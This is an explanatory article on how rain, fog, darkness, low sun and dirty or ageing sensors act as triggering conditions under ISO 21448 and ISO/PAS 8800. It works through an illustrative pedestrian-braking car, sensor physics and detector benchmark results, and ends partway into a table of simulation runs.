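# Weather, lighting and sensor degradation as triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

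## What the two standards cover and the terms they use

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are two safety documents for road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448, issued in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a driving function's specification or limits in its performance, rather than from faults. ISO/PAS 8800, issued in December 2024, extends this approach to vehicle components that use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning. Rain, darkness, glare and dirty or worn sensors are relevant to both documents because each can prevent a camera from detecting a person even when nothing in the camera has broken.

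Take a car with emergency braking for pedestrians, meant for city streets at up to 50 km/h. A forward-facing camera feeds a detector, a neural network trained to find people in images, and the car brakes when the detector reports someone in its path. The car is an invention and all its figures are illustrative. Of its encounters with pedestrians, 70% happen in clear daylight, 15% on dry nights, 12% in rain and 3% in low sun. One evening a pedestrian steps off the kerb with the sun low behind them, and the detector reports them only when they are 9 metres away. The distance the car needs to stop is

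d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 9 m/s², that comes to about 15 metres. The car is still doing about 37 km/h when it hits the pedestrian. A workshop then checks the camera, the computer and the brakes, and finds every part in order.

### How a car without faults causes harm

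This car has no defect under ISO 26262, the older standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. According to the introduction of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. The causes of danger it lists for a fault-free system include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness against varying sensor input and diverse environmental conditions, and it adds that these factors matter particularly for machine learning. Its scope statement explicitly names emergency intervention systems, so the standard covers the pedestrian brake even though a human drives the car.

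*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies ISO 21448 to software that plans a car's path, describes the standard's hazard model as a chain. The chain starts with a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the example, this is the low sun behind the pedestrian. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is an incomplete specification or limited performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour in a system free of faults. Here the insufficiency is the detector's weakness in strong backlight. As a result, the car brakes too late, which is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the surroundings. If the pedestrian had jumped back, the first three links would have been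 the same but without the harm, which is a good reason not to judge such a system by its accidents alone.

The detector's weakness leads to late braking through an output insufficiency, which is an inadequate output from an element of the system. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on this concept. An output insufficiency may or may not be enough to endanger anyone. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), a study in which a language model looks up passages of safety standards, reproduces some of ISO 21448's content on insufficiencies. An insufficiency in one element counts as single-point or multiple-point, depending on the architecture. The example car relies on its camera alone, so the detector's weakness is a single-point insufficiency. If the car also had a radar that could call for braking, the same weakness would be a multiple-point insufficiency, because both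 sensors would have to miss the pedestrian. The reproduced passages allow lower validation targets for multiple-point insufficiencies, subject to considerations of independence. Independence matters a great deal for weather because a single downpour reaches every sensor on the car at once.

Weather, light and the state of a sensor's surface and optics are one group of triggering conditions. They can be called "environmental triggering conditions", although this is not an ISO term.

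### Why rain is not always a triggering condition

A triggering condition has to trigger something, and whether a given kind of bad weather does so depends on the system, so a list of every kind of bad weather is not a list of triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* illustrates this with a radar whose field of view is too narrow for curved roads. In one scenario, nothing activates this limit and the system works as intended. In another, a slower vehicle is ahead in the same lane on a curve, the same radar detects it late, and the scenario is hazardous.

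*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The method generates candidate scenarios and executes each in a simulator from time 0 to an end time T. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if, at any moment in that interval, the run violates a safety constraint for the autonomous system, which the paper writes as g(AS) < 0. (ISO's definition is narrower, since it picks out a condition within the scenario. After a failed run somebody still has to work out whether the sun did it, or the pedestrian's dark coat.)

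For the example car, g is the distance at which the detector reports the pedestrian minus the distance the car needs to stop. In low sun, g is 9 − 15 = −6 metres, so the low sun is a triggering condition. If the car is limited to 30 km/h, it stops in about 6.4 metres and g rises to about +2.6 metres, so the same low sun on the same street is no longer a triggering condition.

Rain can be a triggering condition for the car even when it does not impair the detector. Suppose the detector reports pedestrians at 18 metres in both dry weather and a light shower. On a dry road that leaves 3 metres to spare. On a wet road the deceleration may drop to 6 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to about 20 metres and reduces g to −2. The functional insufficiency in this case is in the specification, because whoever set the required detection distance assumed dry asphalt.

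So the list of triggering conditions applies to one version of one system. A new camera, a retrained network or a different top speed can add or remove entries. ISO's terms allow for this. ISO's January 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), provides the term "potential functional insufficiency" for use when nobody has yet established that a weakness can lead to hazardous behaviour, and the title of the published Clause 7 includes "potential" twice.

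### Four areas of scenarios and nine clauses

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the developers know about them. In the 2021 draft, known hazardous scenarios are Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios are Area 3. Engineers usually number the harmless ones 1 and 4.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian at noon on a dry street, tested and detected in time | Area 2: a pedestrian against low sun, after a test has shown the late detection |
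| Unknown | Area 4: an untested kind of drizzle that the detector would handle | Area 3: low sun reflected off a wet road, which nobody has thought of and which the detector would not survive |

Developers try to make Areas 2 and 3 small. They shrink Area 2 by improving or restricting the function so that known hazardous scenarios become harmless. Area 3 is harder to shrink because nobody can list the scenarios in it. Developers search for these scenarios, and the ones they find move into Area 2. They have to estimate how much risk remains from the rest.

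Clauses 5 to 13 put this into an order. Developers specify and design the function (Clause 5), identify its hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk (Clause 6), and then look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions (Clause 7). Clause 8 covers modifying the function, which includes restricting it or handing control over, and updating the information for Clause 5, so the sequence loops. Developers also define a verification and validation strategy (Clause 9), evaluate known scenarios (Clause 10) and unknown ones (Clause 11), and reach a recommendation on release (Clause 12). Clause 13 covers the period after customers start using the function. Most of the work on weather and light begins in Clause 7, which has a separate subclause on insufficiencies and triggering conditions related to sensors and actuators.

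### Where a fault ends and an insufficiency begins

The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is less clear for a degrading sensor than the definitions suggest. The most useful test is whether a part has departed from its specification, which makes the problem a fault. If every part meets its specification and the function still fails, the problem is a functional insufficiency. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which are introduced during design and present in every copy of a product, but it treats them separately because they call for different measures. ISO's overview of hazards and the standards that cover them lists weather under both ISO 21448 and the ISO 26262 series. Rain that gets into a connector and shorts it falls under ISO 26262, while rain that blurs the image falls under ISO 21448.

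A fault in the imager, the chip that turns light into a picture, is easy to classify. Dead rows of pixels, for example, are a hardware fault, and hardly anyone would dispute that ISO 26262 covers them.

Ice on the lens is almost as clear a case. The camera meets its specification but its view is blocked, so the ice is an environmental triggering condition. In the 2021 draft, ISO defines fallback as following a failure or the detection of an insufficiency. The entry's examples of what can lead to hazardous behaviour include a sensor blocked by ice and a car leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its makers designed the driving function. The entry does not classify the ice as either a failure or an insufficiency. If the ice is there because a lens heater has failed, however, it is the consequence of a fault, and the analysis of the heater belongs under ISO 26262.

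It is disputable which standard covers an ageing lens. Suppose the supplier's specification allows the lens to lose up to 10% of its light transmission over the life of the car, but the detector starts missing people at night after a loss of 7% (both figures are illustrative). Between 7% and 10%, the lens is within its specification, so the problem is an insufficiency caused by a wrong limit in a requirement. Above 10%, the lens no longer meets its specification, which looks like a fault. But ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic systems, and a lens is glass or plastic. A note in ISO 21448 says that elements of other technologies can be relevant, and gives the optical properties of the windscreen as an example for a camera. One can therefore argue that ISO 21448 applies throughout, or that ISO 26262 applies once the loss exceeds 10%.

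A misaligned bracket is also hard to classify as a fault or an insufficiency. ISO mentions a sensor's location and mounting as relevant to SOTIF because vibration can make its output noisy, but this concerns the bracket as designed. A bracket bent in a car park, or a camera refitted a degree off after a windscreen replacement, no longer matches the design, and most engineers would probably call this a fault. The fault is mechanical, however, and the electronics may be unable to detect it. A bracket that shifts over years of heat and cold but stays within its tolerance would again be an insufficiency.

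Whether a sensor problem is labelled a fault or an insufficiency perhaps matters little for detection. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British Standards Institution, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a traffic-sign detector. A check before the detector's neural network can reject images for low light, high noise or detectable damage such as dead pixels, and the wider system can then go into a safe state. The same check therefore catches both faults and insufficiencies. The label does determine which team is responsible for the analysis, and the obvious risk with an ageing lens is that the functional-safety team and the SOTIF team each leave it to the other.

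### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes the document as a tailoring or extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for a vehicle's AI elements. Its scope partly overlaps with that of ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448 because it does not need situational awareness. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) treats a similar case, an AI estimate of a battery's state of charge, and finds ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a system without complex sensors. A radar function with hand-written rules would fall under ISO 21448 but not ISO/PAS 8800. All three documents apply to the pedestrian detector.

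The first addition is a causal model for the inside of the AI system. ISO describes the document as covering undesired vehicle behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. An AI output insufficiency is an inadequate output of an AI element that can contribute to unsafe vehicle behaviour. The subclauses on the model have headings for a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by safety impact. According to the introduction, the model is used to derive safety requirements for the AI system and measures that reduce risk. In the example, the developers might have collected too few training images with the sun behind the pedestrian (root cause), so the network responds weakly to dark outlines against a bright sky (functional insufficiency) and reports the pedestrian late (AI output insufficiency). The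 late report then enters the ISO 21448 chain. For weather and light, this means the analysis has to go beyond "the network is bad in low sun" and find the reason, which may lie in the data, the camera's exposure control or the choice of network.

Clause 9 is about deriving AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what should go into them: functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, definitions of the input space, AI safety properties, safety analyses, and functional insufficiencies found during operation. The input space is the set of inputs that the AI element has to handle, described by attributes such as rain intensity and illumination. Hawkins divides it into a semantic input space, which describes the world in front of the car (streets, weather, light), and a syntactic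 input space, which describes the data, such as image size and resolution. Changing the camera may alter the syntactic input space without affecting the semantic one.

Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's, and he restates many of the document's binding requirements. A few of them bear directly on weather and light:

- Each refined AI safety requirement has to trace either to a requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to the possible causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.
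- If the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, its developers have to identify that and report it to the people responsible for the surrounding system.
- The life cycle of the datasets has to include safety analyses that look for gaps in the data, the root causes of those gaps and their potential to violate a safety requirement (Clause 11).
- Every test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria, and the test cases together have to verify the requirements adequately within the specified input space (Clause 12).

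The duty to report upwards is easy to overlook but seems to be among the most important. A team that cannot get its detector to work in low sun has to tell the vehicle's developers, who can lower the speed, add a sensor or switch the function off.

Among the remaining clauses, Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technologies and of architectural and development measures. Clause 13 covers the safety analysis of the AI system, including analysis that starts from test results. Clause 14 covers measures during operation, with headings for field data collection and for retraining and re-approval. Annex G gives more on architectural and development measures. In the August 2024 draft, its headings included distributional shift (road conditions that move away from those in the training data), data augmentation and monitoring of a changing environment, all of which matter for a detector used for more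 than one winter. Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence that the system is acceptably safe, which an independent assessor can judge.

### No pass mark for rain or darkness

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a number for the share of pedestrians that a detector may miss in rain, or for the darkness in which it must still work. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO considers it impossible to provide detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because AI applications vary so widely and the state of the art moves so fast. The document concentrates on principles for a project's own assurance argument.

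Clause 6 of ISO 21448 includes the specification of acceptance criteria but gives no number for them. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk at the level of the vehicle, and under the 2021 draft it can be qualitative or quantitative. One of the draft's examples is a reasonable level of risk taken from traffic statistics, "one accident per X km", with no value given for X. The draft's annexes contain a worked example for emergency braking, but it concerns an acceptable rate of false activations, when the car brakes unnecessarily, whereas the example car's problem is failing to brake when it should.

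Developers have to translate the vehicle-level criterion, "one accident per X km", into performance targets, which are limits on the error rates of individual elements. For the pedestrian detector, the natural quantity is the miss rate, the share of pedestrian encounters in which it fails to report the pedestrian in time to brake. ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply this translation. Hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside its scope, and ISO refers developers to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that developers have already broken the vehicle-level criterion down into error rates and assigned them to the AI component, and that this groundwork does not exist for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself and the human takes over on request. The translation should be easier for a pedestrian braking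 system, which has a simpler task, but its developers still have to do it themselves.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires test cases to have pass/fail criteria, but the developer has to choose and defend the values. In an illustrative example, Hawkins requires his traffic-sign detector to reach a mean average precision (a combined score for finding objects and placing them correctly) of at least 0.90 across several levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light. He chose the threshold and the levels himself, and they are not official limits.

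### Present status

ISO publishes a PAS, or "publicly available specification", when a market needs guidance sooner than the full procedure for an International Standard would deliver it. A PAS requires less agreement than an International Standard, and ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it after at most six years. Despite the name, ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS, ISO/PAS 21448:2019. The full standard that replaced it in 2022 extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added Clause 13 on operation.

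ISO/PAS 8800 now seems to be following the same path. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO first planned a new PAS in parts, and that month ISO (2026) still listed a proposal for a PAS 8800-1 on definitions and concepts. It has since abandoned both planned parts, including ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), which it dropped on 16 March. It is replacing them with a series of full International Standards under the number 8800, and registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will cover vocabulary and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain the requirements that apply to any AI technology. ISO intends later parts to refine these for specific methods such as machine learning. The details that matter most for a camera in the rain may therefore come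 last, and until then the December 2024 text is the one to work with.

The second edition of ISO 21448 is also at an early stage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) reached the working draft study stage on 3 July 2026, with the same scope statement as the 2022 edition. According to ISO's August bulletin (2026), it must still go through a committee draft, a draft International Standard and a final confirmation vote. The last two each need approval from at least 75% of the member bodies voting.

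The ISO working group on safety and AI began work on two technical reports on 2 June 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. DIN lists TR 25016 as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and TR 25026 as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). TR 25026 is more closely related to measuring how well a detector works in bad weather. However, ISO technical reports contain no requirements, so developers would still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable in low sun.

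## How weather, light and dirty sensors cause perception errors

Bad weather leads to a perception error in stages, which Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) trace for dense fog in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*. The fog weakens the light on its way to the sensor, and the image loses contrast. This removes or distorts the features that an algorithm needs to recognise a target, and the algorithm makes an error. In a pedestrian braking system, the detector can miss a person, report one who is not there, or put a real one in the wrong place. Which error is likely depends on the physics of the sensor. The example car has only a camera, but its developers may have to add a lidar or a radar, which have their own weather problems.

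### Cameras

Fog droplets deflect part of the light travelling from the pedestrian to the lens, and they also deflect daylight from elsewhere into the same path. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, add fog to simulated driving scenes with Koschmieder's law, which combines the two effects:

I = J·exp(−bR) + A·(1 − exp(−bR)).

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness of the pedestrian in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, R is the distance to the pedestrian, and b is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which the fog removes light. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A)·exp(−bR). The contrast between the pedestrian and the fog behind them therefore shrinks by the factor exp(−bR), so the typical error is to miss a distant pedestrian.

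Rain and snow in the air also reduce contrast, though usually less than dense fog does, and add streaks and white spots that hide small parts of the scene. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises camera tests in which rain made images less clear and altered the edges and brightness of targets. Snow on the ground also changes the background, which can make a pedestrian easier or harder to detect depending on what they are wearing.

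In the dark, a camera collects fewer photons, which makes its image noisier. A pixel that collects N photons has random noise of about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. With 10,000 photons the ratio is 100, and with 100 photons it is only 10. A dark coat outside the headlight beam can be indistinguishable from the noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in a hundredth of a second.

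Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, which record no further detail once they reach their maximum value. If the exposure control preserves detail in the bright sky, a pedestrian in front of it appears nearly black. Otherwise, the sky turns white and the pedestrian's outline may disappear. Sunlight that scatters inside the lens or windscreen also reduces contrast across the whole image. Xing and colleagues cite the 2016 crash in which a Tesla's camera system did not recognise a white trailer against a brightly lit sky. Glare can also make the system detect objects that aren't there, such as when the sun reflects off a wet road.

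Water on the camera's cover, unlike water in the air, is too close for the camera to focus on. A drop there acts as a small, badly shaped lens that bends light and blurs part of the image, so the detector may miss a person behind it or draw the box around them in the wrong place. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates this by adding directional blur and randomly placed droplets to images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and also includes versions with dirt, soiling and scratches. Dirt mostly blocks light, while ice can both block and bend it. Special lens surfaces only partly solve the problem. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews surfaces that repel water and surfaces that spread it into a film, and reports that rain still affected the image with both types in a simulated drive.

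### Lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the reflections take to return, producing a set of points in three dimensions called a point cloud. Because the sensor supplies its own light, darkness does not impair it, although strong sunlight adds noise at the receiver. Fog weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) gives the one-way transmission through uniform fog as exp(−bR), where b is the fog's attenuation coefficient and R is the distance to the target, so a return keeps exp(−2bR) of the power it would have in clear air.

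The value of b follows from the meteorological optical range V, which is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% and is roughly what people mean by visibility. Solving exp(−b·V) = 0.05 gives b = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V, the relation that *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses. At a range of 50 metres, b is about 0.06 per metre.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Contrast left for a camera, exp(−bR) | Lidar return left, exp(−2bR) |
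|---|---|---|
| 6.4 m (stopping distance at 30 km/h) | 68% | 46% |
| 15 m (stopping distance at 50 km/h) | 41% | 17% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

A lidar can still detect a pedestrian at 30 metres in fog if the pedestrian's return in clear air is at least 37 times the weakest return the lidar can register, so these percentages do not mean that a lidar is worse than a camera in fog. The table also shows how much a lower speed helps, since it shortens the required detection distance and the percentages fall exponentially with that distance.

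The lidar column assumes that fog removes laser light at the same rate as visible light, which is only approximately true. Automotive lidars work in the near infrared, mostly at 905 or 1550 nanometres. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) found that in heavy rain, a 905 nm lidar produced scattered noise points, while a 1550 nm lidar lost many points and much of its intensity because water absorbs that wavelength. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues against calculating the light that fog scatters back to the sensor from visibility alone. Droplet size also matters, so two fogs with the same visibility can produce different point clouds.

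Fog makes a lidar report false objects by reflecting its light back to the sensor. When the echo from nearby droplets is stronger than the weakened echo from a pedestrian, the sensor records the droplets instead. That pulse causes two errors, removing a point from the pedestrian and adding a false one in the air in front of the car. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark that adds artificial damage to lidar data, applies this stronger-echo rule to each point. Weather-chamber measurements in *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) fit this account, since the points from fog or rain and the valid points together equalled the number of points in clear air.

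*LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of several lidars, found that in fog all of them recorded a ring of false points around the sensor. In artificial rain of 30 mm/h, the same lidars also recorded "rain pillars", columns of points that a detector could mistake for an obstacle, although the chamber's uneven spray probably caused some of them. *LIBRE* did not find that rain weakened the reflections from real objects, but *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) found that it did at longer distances. The 2023 paper also found that rain affected lidar significantly more than radar.

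Fog can severely reduce the range at which a lidar detects people. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a test in which a lidar detected a person from 47 metres in thinner fog but from only 13 metres in dense fog, with very few points to recognise them by. The 13-metre range is shorter than the 15 metres the example car needs.

Water or dirt on the sensor's cover also weakens the light twice, on the way out and on the way back. For example, if a film lets through 70% of the light each way, the return is 49% as strong as it would be with a clean cover.

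### When heavier rain gives better lidar data

In *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021) found that heavier rain did not always degrade lidar data more. They put five lidars with different scanning technologies into a 30-metre chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, kept the sensor covers dry, and recorded a fixed scene with calibrated targets in artificial rain and fog. According to Xia and colleagues, who summarise the results for rain rates from 20 to 120 mm/h, the number of points on the target fell at medium to high rates and partly recovered at 120 mm/h.

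The likely reason is drop size. Rain rate measures how much water falls, but the loss of laser light depends on how much area the drops block. A drop of diameter D has a cross-section of πD²/4 and a volume of πD³/6, so a given volume of water blocks an area proportional to 1/D. If the drops are twice as wide, the same amount of water in the air blocks half as much light. The chamber's operators change nozzles and pressure to reach different rain rates, which changes the size of the drops as well as the amount of water.

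Results from other studies differ on the trend. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, performance degraded steadily in one test at up to 50 mm/h, while in another at 20 to 40 mm/h the echoes weakened but the number of points hardly changed. In the 2019 de-noising study, more rain also did not necessarily produce more scattered points, but that study used the same French facility, so it is not fully independent support. Montalban and colleagues cite an outdoor test in natural rain in which the number of target points fell as the rain got heavier. The non-monotonic result may therefore be due more to artificial rain, which has its own accuracy problems, than to weather. It still matters for tests in such a chamber, because a system that passes at the heaviest setting may fail at a lighter one.

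### Radar

Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, at least a hundred times the diameter of a fog droplet, so its waves pass through fog almost undisturbed. Radar also works in darkness and when facing the sun. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength, so rain weakens the signal and sends back echoes. The weaker signal can cause the radar to miss a pedestrian, who reflects far less than a car, and the echoes can appear as false objects.

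Water on a radar's cover can weaken the signal more than rain in the air, because liquid water absorbs millimetre waves strongly and the signal passes through the film twice. Wet snow on the cover has a similar effect, but dust and ice absorb little when dry. Radar is also prone to position errors in any weather because its angular resolution is lower than a lidar's, and it may merge a person standing beside a parked van with the van.

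Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, measured how well a radar and a lidar detect pedestrians under controlled rain and fog. They then built a model that predicts the loss in detection performance for sensors with other specifications, because changing the sensor would otherwise mean repeating the tests. General statements about radar and rain are hard to apply in practice because they have to hold for the specific radar on the car.

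Panwar and colleagues report that adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density. The result is plausible, but they simulated no fog effects in the radar data. The study therefore shows how much radar helps if fog does not affect it, but it does not test that assumption.

### Lost information and learned weakness

A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog either because the sensor data no longer contain the pedestrian or because the neural network fails to detect a pedestrian who is in the data, and these two causes need different remedies.

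Suppose that in clear air the pedestrian differs from the background by 40 of the image's 255 grey levels (again an illustrative figure). In the 50-metre fog, the difference falls to about 16 levels at 15 metres, just under 7 at 30 metres and 0.1 at 100 metres. At 100 metres, the difference disappears in the noise, and no model can restore the lost information. At 15 metres, a person looking at the image would probably find the pedestrian easily. If the network does not, it has a learned weakness, perhaps because its training images contained no fog.

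The limit can be written down. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of sensor data when a pedestrian is there and P₀ the distribution when the street is empty. For every possible detector,

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D(P₁, P₀),

where D is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If fog reduces D to 0.6, a detector that raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes can find at most 65% of the pedestrians. More training does not change this, and neither does software that removes fog from the image, since it works from the same data. Only new information helps, such as a second sensor or more frames as the car gets closer.

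Training can fix a learned weakness. Panwar and colleagues tried removing fog from images before passing them to a detector trained on clear scenes, and also tried training the detector directly on foggy scenes. Direct training worked better, and training on several fog densities worked better than training on one. The foggy images must therefore still have contained useful information that the detector trained on clear scenes was not using. However, the dataset consists of about 133,000 simulated frames and labels only vehicles, so it is unclear how well these results apply to pedestrians in real fog.

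Sometimes the network responds to an object, but too weakly for the detector to report it. A detector gives each detection a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a separate threshold for each weather condition can recover objects that a fixed threshold misses, while statistically bounding the expected share of misses and stating the increase in false alarms. Lowering a threshold requires far fewer resources than retraining the network, but it cannot help when so much information is lost that a pedestrian scores no higher than an empty street.

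Developers can reasonably require invariance, meaning that the detector's output stays the same when the weather changes, only while the sensor data still contains information about the pedestrian. Once that information is lost, no detector can meet the requirement, and one that appeared to meet it would be guessing. The detector's team then has to report the gap to the vehicle's developers. Whether the requirement is reasonable depends on distance as well as weather. In the same fog, it is reasonable at 15 metres but not at 100.

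For the example car, this means checking the raw images from the evening when the detector reported the pedestrian at 9 metres. If the images from 15 metres show a dark outline against the sky, the weakness is learned, and more training images with low sun may fix it. If the outline is overexposed to white, more training images will not help. Better detection after retraining proves that the information was in the images, but if detection does not improve, the new images may just have been too few or of the wrong kind.

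### Measured losses in real weather

For a long time researchers had little real bad-weather data to test on. Foggy Driving (2018) has only 101 images. Its companion, Foggy Cityscapes, adds synthetic fog to clear images, but its densest setting corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, at which objects 30 metres away keep 55% of their contrast. Good results on it are therefore little evidence of how a system performs when visibility is 50 metres. Seeing Through Fog (2020) greatly expanded the real data, with about 10,000 kilometres of driving recorded by cameras, lidar, radar and infrared sensors. ACDC (2021) added 4,006 camera images of fog, rain, snow and night.

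*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) also uses ACDC as its test set. It compares five detectors trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested on ACDC without further training. The metric, mAP50, is a form of mean average precision, which is calculated from precision, the share of reports that are correct, and recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. A report counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by more than half. Three of the five detectors scored as follows for people.

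| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m (single-stage network) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage network) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| DETR (transformer) | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

For YOLO11m, the strongest of the five in clear weather, this is a loss of 10% in fog, 24% in rain, 10% in snow and 35% at night. Nearly all of the loss at night comes from missed people, as precision fell only from 75% to 74% while recall fell from 55% to 36%. At night, a pedestrian braking system built on this detector would seldom brake for false detections but would miss many more people.

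These miss rates show how the conditions rank and roughly how large the losses are, but they do not measure how often the example car would miss a pedestrian it needs to detect. The labels include small, distant people whom the car does not yet need to detect, and the test judges single images, whereas a braking system receives many frames as the car approaches a pedestrian.

Even those figures need some care, because the baseline comes from American roads and the bad-weather images from Swiss ones, so part of each loss may be due to different cameras and streets. ACDC includes clear-weather images of the same places, which would have made a cleaner baseline. Averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682). The fog images contain only 23 buses, but these count as much in the average as 2,134 cars. The 91% loss for trucks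 at night is based on only 22 trucks. For automatic pedestrian braking, only the figures for people are relevant, and the average does not show their 10% loss in fog.

Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of clear-weather performance they retain. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m scores higher for people in every condition in the table, so a developer who chose by the ranking would get the worse detector for people. DETR loses only 1% for people in snow, largely because its clear-weather score was already so low.

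A detector's confidence does not reveal the problem either. Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence in its detections and the share of them that are correct. For YOLO11m, the gap was smaller at night (0.014) than by day (0.021), even though the detector missed far more people at night. The measure covers only detections, so it leaves out missed pedestrians.

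The detectors had never trained on bad weather, so their performance dropped both because the images held less information and because the detectors had not learned to handle such conditions. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed. The example car's developers would train on rain and night data and should expect smaller drops, but how much smaller is unknown from this experiment. ACDC also has no category for low sun, the condition in which the example car failed.

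### When conditions combine

Two conditions together can be worse than either suggests alone, as with fog at night. By day, light from a pedestrian crosses the fog once on its way to the camera. When headlights are the only source of light, the light must cross the fog twice, so the amount returning from the pedestrian falls by exp(−2bR), as it does for a lidar. The fog also scatters part of the headlight beam back into the lens. In the 50-metre fog, the camera then receives 2.7% of the light it would receive in clear air from a pedestrian 30 metres away. Similarly, dust on the windscreen can be harmless until the sun is low enough to light it up.

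The largest recent study of combinations comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the open-source driving simulator CARLA to drive a car towards a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's position, placed objects in front of the sign or altered the sign itself, and ran five detectors on the images. They counted a run as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed above that level.

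Fog and a low sun angle had the greatest effect of all the weather settings, and the spread of the confidence scores was widest when the two coincided. The lowest sun setting in the first set of 972 runs was 10 degrees below the horizon, so this finding is mostly about fog in the dark. Checking for a wide spread will not catch every error, because the spread is narrow when all the detectors miss the sign together, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

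Individual runs from the study make it possible to separate the weather from the obstruction.

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence is high enough |
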